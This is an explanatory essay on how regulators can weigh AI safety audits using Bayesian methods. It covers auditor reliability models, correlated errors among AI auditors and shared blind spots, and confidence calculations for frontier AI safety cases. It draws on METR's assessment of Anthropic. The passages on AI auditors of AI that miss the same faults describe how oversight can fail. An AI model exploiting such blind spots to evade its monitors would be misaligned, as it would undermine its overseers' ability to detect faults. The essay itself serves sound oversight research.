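
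This raises the odds that the developer meets the standard from 1.5 to about 3.0, which is a probability of 0.75. Jeffrey conditioning gave 0.68. The gap matters more when the auditor is less sure, as these illustrative results show:

| Auditor's stated confidence that the safeguard works | Probability of H if this is the regulator's final probability of E | Probability of H if this is a likelihood ratio |
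|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 69% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Whether an auditor's report is good or bad news can depend on how the regulator interprets the auditor's stated confidence. If the auditor is "60% confident", treating that figure as a final probability lowers the regulator's probability from 0.60 to 0.53, but treating it as a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises it to 0.66.

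The regulator already gave the safeguard a probability of 0.69 before the audit, so ending up at 0.60 is a loss of confidence. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 favours the safeguard whatever the regulator believed before. A final probability is neutral when it equals the prior, here 0.69, while a likelihood ratio is neutral at 1, which corresponds to "50% confident". Any stated confidence between 50% and 69% therefore lowers the regulator's probability if it is read as a final probability, and raises it if it is read as a likelihood ratio.

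Mathematically, any Jeffrey update on E is also a virtual-evidence update, with a likelihood ratio equal to the new odds of E divided by the old odds. Moving the probability of E from 0.69 to 0.80 takes a ratio of about 1.8. The only disagreement is over what the auditor meant by "80% confident", which is ambiguous in plain English.

An auditor can remove the ambiguity by stating how confident they were before testing the safeguard. If an auditor who is now 80% confident that it works started at 50%, they have found evidence with a ratio of 4. If they started at 69%, the ratio is 1.8. If they started at 90%, the ratio is 4/9, which is evidence against the safeguard, because their odds have fallen from 9 to 4. If the regulator in the illustrative example applied these ratios, the probability that the developer meets the standard would be 0.75, 0.68 or 0.46 respectively.

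The auditor should state the probability before and after the work, or the likelihood ratio, and say which condition the figures refer to. They should also list any evidence from outside the audit. The scale should be fine enough to separate small probabilities. METR recommended that Anthropic's next staff survey include an answer such as "Very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or let people write in any percentage. The same advice applies to auditors, because their "low" and "plausible" can cover as wide a range as the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey.

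If an auditor gives only a final figure, a regulator can reasonably adopt it as their own probability of E, provided the auditor had seen everything the regulator had and more. This is often roughly true of a team that has spent months inside a company, but less true of a specialist who was given one monitor and one test environment. Treating the figure as a likelihood ratio is right only if the auditor started from even odds, which people seldom do.

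### Who judges how far to trust the auditor

Both calculations take the auditor's confidence at face value. Schum, quoted by Taroni and colleagues, saw this as the main difference between Jeffrey's approach and his own, cascaded inference. In Jeffrey's approach, the witness assesses their own credibility, whereas in cascaded inference the recipient of the report assesses it, as the regulator did by supplying the true and false pass rates.

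An auditor may misjudge its own reliability. With the illustrative error rates, a plain pass raises the probability that the safeguard works to 0.84. If the auditor instead says it is "80% confident" and the regulator reads that as a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability rises to 0.90. The hedged report leaves the regulator more confident than the plain pass would, because the regulator has replaced its own low estimate of the auditor's reliability with the auditor's higher one.

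METR, for example, refused to make this exchange when it assessed the staff survey. Anthropic's employees had given their own probabilities, as in Jeffrey's case. METR didn't simply average them, because its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately. It also noted that the survey's title and wording might lead staff to give answers that made the model look less capable. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

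A regulator can combine both assessments by treating the words "80% confident" as the report R and asking how often this auditor writes them about safeguards that work and about ones that don't. Suppose, with new illustrative figures, that the auditor writes them about 30% of working safeguards and 15% of broken ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2, regardless of what the auditor believes it to be, and the probability that the developer meets the standard rises to 0.69. This is the soundest of the calculations but the hardest to carry out, because it needs a record of the auditor's past statements checked against the truth. It also needs separate rates for each statement the auditor might make, whereas a pass-or-fail report needs only two rates in total.

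### When the regulator isn't sure what the auditor concluded

A regulator may also be unsure what the auditor reported. The company may have sent a redacted summary, or an official may have heard about the audit second-hand from a board member. Jeffrey imagined someone deep in a tunnel while two witnesses shout in whether it is hot outside. The listener doubts that the witnesses are reliable and isn't quite sure what either of them said.

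Redaction doesn't always have this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. But METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded, although they can't check most of the reasons.

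A summary can also leave out the uncertainty in a conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Anthropic was describing its own work, so this was not an audit, but a company summarising an auditor's opinion could leave out uncertainty in the same way. A careful regulator reading such a summary would allow for the chance that the original opinion was less favourable.

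Taroni and colleagues worked out in 2020 how to handle this, and Taroni and colleagues built a graphical model for the calculation in 2024. They apply Jeffrey's rule to R instead of E. With two possible reports, a pass and a fail, their formula for the new probability of H comes down to

P1(H) = P0(H | R) × P1(R) + P0(H | not-R) × P1(not-R)

where P1(R) is the regulator's probability, after reading the summary, that the auditor reported a pass. The other terms already allow for the auditor's errors. In the illustrative example a definite pass gives 0.71 and a definite fail gives 0.21. If the regulator is 80% sure that the blacked-out report was a pass, the result is 0.80 × 0.71 + 0.20 × 0.21, or 0.61.

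This is hardly any change from the prior of 0.60, again because of what the regulator already expected. Of the 10,000 imagined developers, 7,795 receive a pass, so the regulator gave a pass a probability of 0.78 before opening the summary. Reading it raised that probability only to 0.80. If the summary left the regulator only 70% sure of a pass, the probability that the developer meets the standard would fall to 0.56, although a pass would still be much more likely than a fail.

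Taroni and colleagues express the weight of such evidence as a generalised Bayes factor. A Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, and for a definite report it equals the likelihood ratio. To write the general version, let *r* be P1(R) and *p* be P0(R), the probability of a pass before and after being the only things that the summary changes:

Bayes factor = [(*r*/*p*) × P(R | H) + ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) × P(not-R | H)] / [(*r*/*p*) × P(R | not-H) + ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) × P(not-R | not-H)]

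With *r* = 0.80 and *p* = 0.78, the illustrative Bayes factor is about 1.04. When *r* is 1, the terms for a fail disappear, *p* cancels, and the formula gives 1.6, the Bayes factor for a definite pass.

Unless *r* is 0 or 1, however, *p* does not cancel. Because *p* depends on the prior probability of H, so does the Bayes factor for an uncertain report. In the 2020 paper's medical example, an analyst is 70% sure that a test result is positive. With a prior probability of disease of 0.1, the Bayes factor is 8.2, which favours disease, but with a prior of 0.9 it is 0.42, which counts against disease. Taroni and colleagues point out that the factor measures a change in support, not the support itself.

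The weight of an uncertain report depends on the reader's prior, so it can't be published as a single figure for each reader to combine with their own prior. European forensic guidelines ask scientists to state the value of their findings as a Bayes factor. Scientists can do this without knowing what the court believes only if the result is clear. Similarly, two regulators with different priors could not agree even on how much an uncertain audit summary should count.

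Reading the summary as virtual evidence avoids the problem. Suppose its wording is four times as probable after a pass as after a fail. The illustrative likelihood ratio for H is then (0.9225 × 4 + 0.0775) / (0.565 × 4 + 0.435), or about 1.4, for every regulator who accepts the other inputs. A regulator who starts at a probability of 0.60 moves to 0.68. The regulator has to judge how companies word their summaries. This isn't easy, but it is a more natural question than how sure one is of a pass, all things considered.

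### Two objections to Jeffrey conditioning

Critics object that the order of the updates can change the result. For example, one auditor might be 80% confident that the monitor works (E) and another 60% confident. If the regulator adopts each figure in turn as the final probability of E, the second report overwrites the first. The illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard ends at 0.68 if the 80% report arrives last, or 0.53 if the 60% report does.

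The order in which the regulator considers the reports can matter even when they concern different things. Suppose the second audit tests whether night staff can act on the monitor's alarms. They can at 90% of developers that meet the standard and at 40% of those that don't, and this is otherwise unrelated to whether the monitor works. One report leads the regulator to set the probability that the monitor works at 0.80, and the other leads it to set the probability that night staff can act at 0.50. The final probability that the developer meets the standard is 0.54 if the regulator considers the monitor report first and 0.61 if it considers the staff report first. In the first case, the staff report also makes the regulator doubt the developer in general, which lowers the probability that the monitor works from 0.80 to 0.73. In the second, the regulator sets that probability last, so it stays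 at 0.80.

The best reply is that the two sequences give the regulator different evidence, not the same evidence in a different order. Raising the monitor's probability from its original 0.69 to 0.80 takes a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The bad news about the night staff lowers that probability to 0.62, and raising it from there to 0.80 takes a ratio of 2.5. The second sequence ought to end higher because it contains stronger evidence for the monitor. If both auditors report likelihood ratios instead of final probabilities, the order makes no difference, because the regulator multiplies the ratios and gets the same product either way.

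Taroni and colleagues also quote a defence by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued that no other rule is general enough to cover every case of the kind Jeffrey described. This is a strong argument for anyone who has settled on a new probability of E and wants to know what follows for H. It doesn't help a regulator decide what that new probability should be, which is the problem in the case of the two auditors. If the second auditor had read the first one's work and still arrived at 60%, the later figure should replace the earlier one. If they worked separately, the regulator shouldn't adopt either figure outright.

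The other objection is that the prior can be counted twice. An auditor who has run no tests may still think well of the developer and give it, say, a 0.77 probability of meeting the standard. Developers that meet the standard usually have working safeguards, so the auditor can honestly report being 80% confident that the monitor works. A regulator who applies Jeffrey's rule to that figure will raise the probability that the developer meets the standard from 0.60 to 0.68, even though nothing has been tested. The auditor has reasoned from the developer's reputation to the monitor, and the regulator has reasoned back from the monitor to the developer. If the regulator's prior already reflected that reputation, the regulator has now counted it twice. Treating the 80% as a likelihood ratio instead would raise the probability further, to 0.75.

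Defenders of the rule can fairly answer that it doesn't apply here, because it assumes the report affects the probability of H only by changing the probability of E, and the auditor's opinion is really about H. But a regulator can't tell this from the figure alone and has to ask the auditor what produced it.

METR's May review is unusually clear about which outside evidence led METR to agree with Anthropic. A regulator who follows the news had probably already taken into account the lack of public reports of automated research, and METR had published many of its test results separately. For that regulator, the new evidence is mainly METR's low opinion of the staff survey and some private information from Anthropic. METR says the private information was meaningful evidence of lower risk but not enough on its own. Although METR agrees with Anthropic, a regulator who had put much trust in the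 survey might reasonably be more worried after reading the review.

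## When nobody knows how reliable the auditor is

The illustrative auditor so far passes 95% of safeguards that work and 40% of those that don't, but a real regulator would know neither figure. The regulator might settle on 40% as a fair guess while admitting that this particular firm could be very strict or very lax. That extra doubt makes no difference for a single report, but it matters when the same auditor reports again or when several auditors could be making the same mistake.

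### One report

Suppose the auditor is equally likely to be strict, passing 5% of broken safeguards, or lax, passing 75% of them. Both kinds pass 95% of working safeguards. These rates, like the other invented figures below, are illustrative. If 200 broken safeguards are split evenly between strict and lax auditors, the strict auditors pass 5 and the lax auditors pass 75. In total, 80 of the 200 pass, which is 40%, the average of the two rates.

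A pass from this auditor therefore multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, just as it would if the regulator knew the false pass rate to be exactly 0.40. In symbols, if *f* is the unknown false pass rate, then

P(R | not-E) = sum over all values of *f* of P(*f*) × *f*

which is the mean of *f*. The same goes for the true pass rate. How widely the possible rates are spread around their means doesn't enter the calculation.

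A regulator who averages the likelihood ratios for strict and lax auditors should weight each by that kind of auditor's share of the broken safeguards that passed. A pass from a strict auditor has a ratio of 19, and a pass from a lax one has a ratio of about 1.3. Of the 80 broken safeguards that passed, 75 got through a lax auditor, so the weights are 5/80 for strict and 75/80 for lax. The average is then 2.4, and the illustrative probability that the safeguard works is 0.84. Equal weights would raise the average to about 10 and the probability to 0.96, which is too high.

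The result holds only if the auditor's reliability is unrelated to whether the safeguard works. If developers with broken safeguards chose lax auditors 90% of the time, the average false pass rate would be 0.68 and the ratio only 1.4.

### A second report from the same auditor

Suppose the same auditor retests the same unchanged safeguard and passes it again. If the false pass rate were known to be 0.40, and the auditor's errors in the two tests were independent, a broken safeguard would pass both with probability 0.16. Two passes would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9025/0.16, or about 5.6.

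The calculation changes when the auditor's strictness is unknown. A strict auditor passes a broken safeguard twice with probability 0.0025, and a lax one does so with probability 0.5625. The average is 0.28, so two passes have a likelihood ratio of only 3.2. The illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard rises from 0.71 after one pass to 0.74 after the second, rather than to 0.77.

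The second pass adds little because, if the safeguard is broken, the auditor who passed it the first time is almost certainly lax and would probably pass it again. The second pass multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by about 1.3. Later passes do no better, since a pass from a lax auditor raises the odds by only about that much.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, give a general version for a source that is equally accurate whichever answer is true. They start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the source's record of *c* correct and *w* incorrect answers. One pass then multiplies the odds by (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1), and a second brings the total to

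[(*c* + 1)(*c* + 2)] / [(*w* + 1)(*w* + 2)]

If an auditor has been right 8 times and wrong twice, one pass has a ratio of 3. Two passes have a ratio of 7.5, compared with 9 if they were independent. With a record of 80 right and 20 wrong, two passes have a ratio of 14.4, compared with 14.9 if they were independent. A long record almost removes the problem because it leaves little doubt about the auditor's accuracy. With no record, the ratio is 1 however often the auditor repeats the pass, because someone who has no reason to think an auditor is better than a coin toss can't learn anything from its opinion.

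### Reliable, or a rubber stamp

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) describes a source of unknown quality more simply. It assumes that a scientific instrument is either perfectly reliable or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive reading at some fixed rate, *a*, regardless of the facts. The scientist doesn't know which kind the instrument is and gives it a probability *r* of being reliable.

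To apply this to audits, let the auditor report directly on H, whether the developer meets the standard. Suppose the auditor has an even chance of being reliable and otherwise passes 80% of developers regardless of merit. Then

P(pass | H) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

P(pass | not-H) = (1 − *r*)*a* = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

A pass is 2.25 times as likely if the developer meets the standard as if it doesn't. A fail has a probability of 0.10 if the developer meets the standard and 0.60 if it doesn't, so it is six times as likely if the developer falls short. If the prior probability that the developer meets the standard (H) is 0.60, as in the illustration, a pass raises it to 0.77 and a fail lowers it to 0.20.

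The report also changes how far the regulator should trust the auditor, as the same illustrative figures show for 1,000 audits:

| Auditor | Developer | Number | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Meets the standard | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Reliable | Does not meet it | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Rubber stamp | Meets the standard | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Rubber stamp | Does not meet it | 200 | 160 | 40 |

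Reliable auditors issue 300 of the 700 passes and 200 of the 300 fails. The probability that the auditor is reliable therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.43 after a pass and rises to 0.67 after a fail. A pass lowers the probability because rubber stamps pass 80% of developers, while reliable auditors pass only the 60% that deserve it.

With *h* for the prior probability of H, the probability that the auditor is reliable after a pass is

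*hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

This is higher than *r* exactly when *h* is higher than *a*. A regulator who already thought 90% of developers met the standard would trust this auditor slightly more after a pass.

Trust can recover if other auditors agree. If a second, independent auditor of the same kind also passes the developer, the illustrative probability that the first is reliable rises from 0.43 to 0.49. After a third pass it reaches 0.52, higher than where it began. This is because the other two passes have raised the probability of H to 0.88, so a reliable auditor would now be expected to give a pass. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people reason this way. Participants who heard several sources support an unlikely claim trusted the sources less after the first report and more as others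 agreed, as the model predicts.

Bovens and Hartmann also ask whether it is better to get a second reading from the same instrument or from a different one. In the illustrative case, two passes have a ratio of 2.56 if they come from one auditor and 5.06 if they come from independent auditors. A different auditor is better whenever (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) is less than one half. The same auditor would be better only if it were probably unreliable and unreliable auditors usually failed developers, because two passes would then be strong evidence that the auditor was reliable. But an auditor who wants repeat business from developers is more likely to err by passing too many.

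The model gives an odd result when the same auditor passes a developer and later fails it, though the developer hasn't changed. The auditor can't be perfectly reliable, so in the model it must be a rubber stamp. Both reports are then uninformative, and the probability of H returns to 0.60. If the pass and the fail had come from different auditors, the probability would be 0.36.

Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as randomisers. Few audit firms are perfect, and few ignore the facts altogether. Haenni and Hartmann partly answer this objection by insisting that such a model describes what we know about a source, not how it behaves. Their answer works for a single report, because the regulator would treat a half-trusted auditor like one with a true pass rate of 0.90 and a false pass rate of 0.40. If that auditor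 tested the safeguard instead of the whole standard, a pass would raise the probability of H to 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 from the usual illustrative rates. The answer works less well for repeated reports, because a good auditor can make one mistake, and a regulator would be foolish to discard everything it had said about a developer because of it.

### A sliding scale of reliability

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows for auditors who are good but imperfect. An auditor's reliability, *x*, is the probability that their answer is true. An auditor with a reliability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and one below 0.5 is wrong more often than right. The regulator spreads their belief over all values of *x* from 0 to 1. A pass then multiplies the odds of H by *m*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean of that distribution, so once again only the mean matters for one report.

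After a pass, the regulator multiplies the probability of each value of *x* by

*x* × P(H) + (1 − *x*) × (1 − P(H))

which is the chance that an auditor with that reliability would have passed the developer, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the regulator starts with a mean of 2/3 and a distribution that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The illustrative results differ from those of the rubber-stamp model in an important way:

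| | Bovens and Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of trust | Probability that the auditor is reliable | Expected share of true reports |
| Trust before the report | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Trust after a pass | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Trust after a fail | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Probability of H after a pass | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Probability of H after a fail | 0.20 | 0.43 |

After a pass, the regulator's trust in the auditor changes in opposite directions in the two models. In Olsson's model, trust rises when the auditor agrees with what the regulator already thought likely, as a pass does when the prior is 0.60. Trust would also rise in Bovens and Hartmann's model if a useless auditor passed only half of developers. The direction depends on whether bad auditors favour one answer.

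The model in Olsson (2011), *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, assumes that a source is equally reliable whichever answer is true. Olsson argues that this holds for most sources. A meteorologist who is good at predicting rain, for example, is normally just as good at predicting dry weather. Olsson concedes some exceptions, such as a forecaster who always predicts rain, or a medical test that catches nearly every case of a disease but also gives many false alarms.

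Audits look more like the exceptions. The illustrative auditor, for example, is right about 95% of working safeguards but only 60% of broken ones. A regulator who used Olsson's model on a lenient auditor would wrongly trust the auditor more after each expected pass. The rubber-stamp model is cruder but covers the most likely fault. Olsson's model is better suited to an auditor who both passes broken safeguards and fails working ones, and it doesn't treat a single contradiction as fatal.

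### Learning about an auditor from its own reports

A regulator who keeps one probability that the developer is deficient and another that the auditor is reliable, and revises each separately after every report, will get wrong answers. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain why in *Formal models of source reliability*. After a pass, the two probabilities are no longer independent, because if the developer turns out to be deficient, the auditor who passed it must have been unreliable. Recording only the two separate probabilities loses that connection.

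The error can be large. With the illustrative rubber-stamp numbers, a regulator who keeps running figures would reach a probability of 0.87 for H after two passes from the same auditor, when the correct answer is 0.79. The regulator would reach 0.42 after a pass followed by a fail, and 0.47 after a fail followed by a pass. The correct answer is 0.60 in either order.

The solution is to keep every report and recalculate from the beginning each time one arrives. Merdes and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people in ordinary life, who can't remember everything a source has told them, but it should be manageable for an agency that receives a few audits a year. They also object that the full calculation always starts from the regulator's initial trust, so the revised trust is a by-product that the calculation never uses. That seems too harsh, because the full calculation does take account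 of what earlier reports imply about the auditor. This is why a first pass from a rubber-stamp auditor multiplies the odds by 2.25, but a second pass from the same auditor multiplies them by only 1.1.

Merdes and colleagues then tested the running-figures versions of both models by simulation. Each simulated person received ten reports from one source on a single yes-or-no question. The person started with a probability of 0.5 that the answer was yes and expected the source's reliability to be about two thirds. The researchers varied both the source's true reliability and how often the true answer was yes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination 1,000 times. For comparison, they included one person who never changed their trust in the source and another who knew its true reliability.

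The two models for revising trust were almost equally accurate, and neither did much better than keeping trust fixed. Under all three methods, a person tended to believe a source that was wrong more often than right. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but someone who starts out mildly trusting a consistent liar sees only consistent reports and takes their consistency as a sign of reliability.

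Knowing how often the answer was yes helped somewhat. If it was nearly always yes or nearly always no, Olsson's model estimated the source's reliability quite well. But the gain in accuracy on the question itself was limited. With very reliable sources, the model sometimes did worse than it had without this information, because it gave prior expectations so much weight that the reports barely affected its answer. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can establish a source's reliability without a record of past answers checked against the truth.

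A regulator has one advantage over the people in these simulations because it can see an audit firm's reports on many developers. Suppose the illustrative auditor, which has a 0.50 probability of being reliable, passes ten different developers in a row. The probability of this is 0.6^10, or about 0.006, for a reliable auditor, because each developer has only a 60% chance of meeting the standard. For a rubber stamp, it is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The ten passes therefore lower the probability that the auditor is reliable to 0.05, and its next pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07.

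This is a useful warning sign, but the conclusion depends on the regulator being right that only 60% of developers meet the standard. If all ten of these developers met it, the regulator has wrongly lost trust in a good auditor. The pass rate alone can't show whether an auditor is reliable. The usual example auditor passes 78% of safeguards, made up of most of the 69% that work and some of the 31% that don't. A flawless auditor would also pass 78% if 78% of safeguards worked. Telling the two auditors apart requires finding out which safeguards really worked, and whether anyone can do that for AI audits is a separate question.

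### Judging the auditor by others like it

Without a checked record of the auditor's own work, the regulator has to judge the auditor by the record of similar sources, and must decide which sources count as similar. It could compare an audit of a developer's monitor with the firm's earlier audits of ordinary software, or with other firms' audits of paying clients. Suppose it estimates a false pass rate of 0.10 from the firm's software audits and 0.60 from the client-paid audits. With these illustrative rates, a pass raises the probability that the developer meets the standard to 0.79 in the first case and to only 0.66 in the second.

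There is a good argument that the evidence can leave this choice open. Both comparisons are relevant, because the firm has done careful work before and the developer is paying for this audit. Nothing the regulator knows shows which fact is the better guide to this case, so the regulator isn't rationally required to prefer one. Two sensible officials could agree on every fact in the audit and still differ about how much to trust it.

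A regulator who must decide on a licence can't suspend judgement indefinitely while waiting for better evidence. Scientists are often in a similar position, with several respectable models of the same data that give different results, and they usually still draw some conclusion.

A better reply is to average the false pass rates from the two comparisons. If the regulator gives them equal weight, the false pass rate is 0.35. Only the average matters for a single report, so the probability that the developer meets the standard is 0.72. But the regulator needs a reason for the weights, and the facts that gave no reason to prefer one comparison may also give no reason to prefer one set of weights. This is a serious objection to presenting 0.72 as the only rational answer, but the regulator can still use it as a working figure, provided it says where the weights came from and shows how much the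 answer moves when they change.

If two levels of trust fit the evidence equally well, an official may reasonably choose between them by considering the consequences of misplaced trust. This can justify caution about an auditor whose mistakes would do serious harm, but not trusting a firm because distrusting it would be awkward.

### Several auditors and shared blind spots

A regulator who doubts one auditor can hire more, which works well if the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes are often related, because auditors may have learned from the same textbooks, use the same testing software or rely on the same AI model to read through records. If the software they share can't detect a certain fault, none of them will find it.

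Some reports agree only because they repeat the same evidence. A consultant may summarise an audit, and a board paper may quote the consultant. The regulator then has three documents based on one set of tests. Huang and colleagues found that two small language models failed to discount such repetition properly, even when the text made clear that each new report only repeated an old one. After eight repetitions, the models' odds had moved by a factor of about three on average, when they shouldn't have moved at all. Special training reduced the factor to about 1.1. An agency that uses AI to process its paperwork should check for this error.

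When auditors do run their own tests, survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions they amount to. If *n* auditors have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the effective number is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0 means that one auditor's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The formula gives the number of independent auditors whose average opinion would be as steady as that of the *n* correlated ones. Five auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. No number of auditors with that correlation can count as more than 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows.

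Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such correlations among AI models. Nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine amounted to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% predicted for independent judges.

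The panel was at most trivially better than its best member. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when given the right answers. Judging sentences isn't the same as auditing a safeguard, so the figure of 2.2 shouldn't be applied directly to audits. But the study is a strong reason not to assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

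People can allow for sources' shared backgrounds when someone points them out. In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, participants trusted a group of sources less after learning that its members had a common background, such as the same poor school. Schum and Martin's participants, by contrast, gave repeated testimony nearly full weight both times. Regulators may do better if each audit lists the tools and models the auditor used, so that they can notice an overlap without searching for it.

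### Common causes of failure

The weight of several passes depends on how often all the auditors would pass the same broken safeguard. The correlation between pairs of auditors doesn't determine that, so although the effective number of auditors is a useful summary, a regulator can't simply put 1.7 passes into Bayes' rule.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering that addresses the point directly. It concerns AI systems that audit other AI systems and may share a model family, software tools or hosting with them. Each shared component has some chance of causing everyone who depends on it to miss a given fault. Let γ be the chance that at least one shared component does so. Otherwise, each auditor misses the fault independently with probability *q*. The chance that all of *k* auditors miss it is

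γ + (1 − γ)*q*^*k*

As *k* grows, the second term approaches zero and the first remains, so adding auditors of the same kind cannot reduce the chance of a miss below γ.

For the illustrative false pass rate of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.5, γ is 0.25 and *q* is 0.20. A quarter of broken safeguards would fool every auditor of this kind, and each auditor would wrongly pass a fifth of the rest. The table compares this with two other cases in which a single auditor also passes 40% of broken safeguards. In the last column, the auditors are either all strict or all lax, and the regulator doesn't know which. Their false pass rates are the ones used earlier, 0.05 if strict and 0.75 if lax.

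| Number of auditors | Broken safeguards per 10,000 that all of them pass, if errors are unrelated | If they share a blind spot | If they share an unknown strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 2,800 | 2,825 |
| 3 | 640 | 2,560 | 2,110 |
| 5 | 102 | 2,502 | 1,187 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,500 | 282 |

A shared blind spot and a shared strictness are almost indistinguishable with two auditors, since both produce a correlation of about 0.5, but they differ ninefold with ten. If the auditors are merely lax, enough of them will eventually catch nearly every fault. But if they share a blind spot, hiring more than two or three wastes money. Passes from any number of such auditors can't multiply the odds that the safeguard works by more than 1/0.25, or 4, so the illustrative probability that the developer meets the standard can't rise above 0.75.

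Adding one auditor with a different blind spot then catches more broken safeguards than adding many with the same one. Two auditors with unrelated errors would both pass 1,600 of the 10,000 broken safeguards, fewer than the 2,500 that would get past any number of similar auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove this result in general and use it in a scheme for grading auditors' independence.

The idea comes from outside AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested whether independently written versions of a program could check one another. The 27 versions, all written to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Other researchers in the same decade explained that this can happen even when programmers share no code, because some inputs are harder than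 others and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard ones.

This precedent also shows a limit of the remedy. Replacing shared software and models removes only the errors that those components cause. Two auditors with nothing in common could still both miss a fault because it is subtle. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and treat the benefit of removing shared components as an upper bound.

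They also calculate that a second AI auditor from the same model family would catch about 10% of the faults that the audited system had missed in itself, and that one from a different vendor would catch about 51%. These figures follow from parameters that they describe as "declared rather than measured". They assume that 90% of the same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause. For the different vendor they use 46%, which they derive from Kohli's panel of sentence judges. The ranking of the two auditors is plausible, but the percentages aren't estimates of how any real auditor performs.

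Even good data on pairs of auditors wouldn't determine the size of the blind spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to Kohli's panel, assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and get a blind spot, γ, of at most 4.6%. But the same pairwise figures also fit a model in which faults vary in difficulty and none is certain to be missed by everyone. Under that model, 0.9% of faults would get past all nine reviewers, not 4.6%. To tell the two models apart, someone who already knows the answers would have to test at least three auditors on the same faults and count how often they all fail.

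## Reporting a grade or a range instead of one probability

Every posterior in the illustrative example depends on rates that nobody has measured. With a false pass rate of 0.40, a pass raises the probability that the developer meets the standard from 0.60 to 0.71. If the false pass rate could be anything from 0.05 to 0.75, the posterior could be anything from 0.81 down to 0.64. The regulator is also guessing what share of deficient developers have a working safeguard. If that share could also be anything from 0.10 to 0.50, rather than exactly 0.30, the posterior's range widens to between 0.62 and 0.91.

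An expert who reports a probability of 0.71 seems to claim more than anyone knows. The expert could instead publish a grade for the quality of the audit, or a range of probabilities with the assumptions behind each end.

### What 95% confidence would take

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a small part of one, the claim that a company would detect any new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim would hold only if monitoring detected the attack within one day, staff revised the safety case within another five, and the company shut the system down within one more.

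Counting the evidence for each step and the assumptions that connect them, the argument had seven components. If all seven must hold, and a failure in one makes failure in another no more likely, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven. To reach 95% with equal confidence *p* in each component,

*p*^7 = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7), or about 0.993

Each component therefore needs 99.3%. If each had only 95%, the whole would have about 70%. A complete safety case is much longer than this fragment, and an argument with 70 components would need more than 99.9% for each.

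Barrett and colleagues also tried a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Seven components, each with a doubt of 1 − *p*, leave an overall confidence of at least 1 − 7(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 6. For this to equal 0.95, the confidence in each component must again be about 99.3%. They describe both methods as assuming independence, but the lower limit from adding doubts holds without it, because the chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of each component's chance of failing.

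The assumption matters more when confidence is lower. If confidence in each of seven components is 95%, confidence that all seven hold could be anywhere from 65%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together. Real components fall somewhere between. In this fragment, the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may depend on the same budget and people, so a staff shortage could break all three.

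The other assumption is that every component is necessary. If two unrelated arguments each support a claim on their own with 80% confidence, the chance that at least one of them holds is 96%. A calculation that treats both as necessary would give 64%. It would also penalise thorough work, since each extra claim a careful developer writes down adds a little doubt. The method that Barrett and colleagues tested lets people raise the figures by hand to correct for this, but the answer then depends on who makes the correction.

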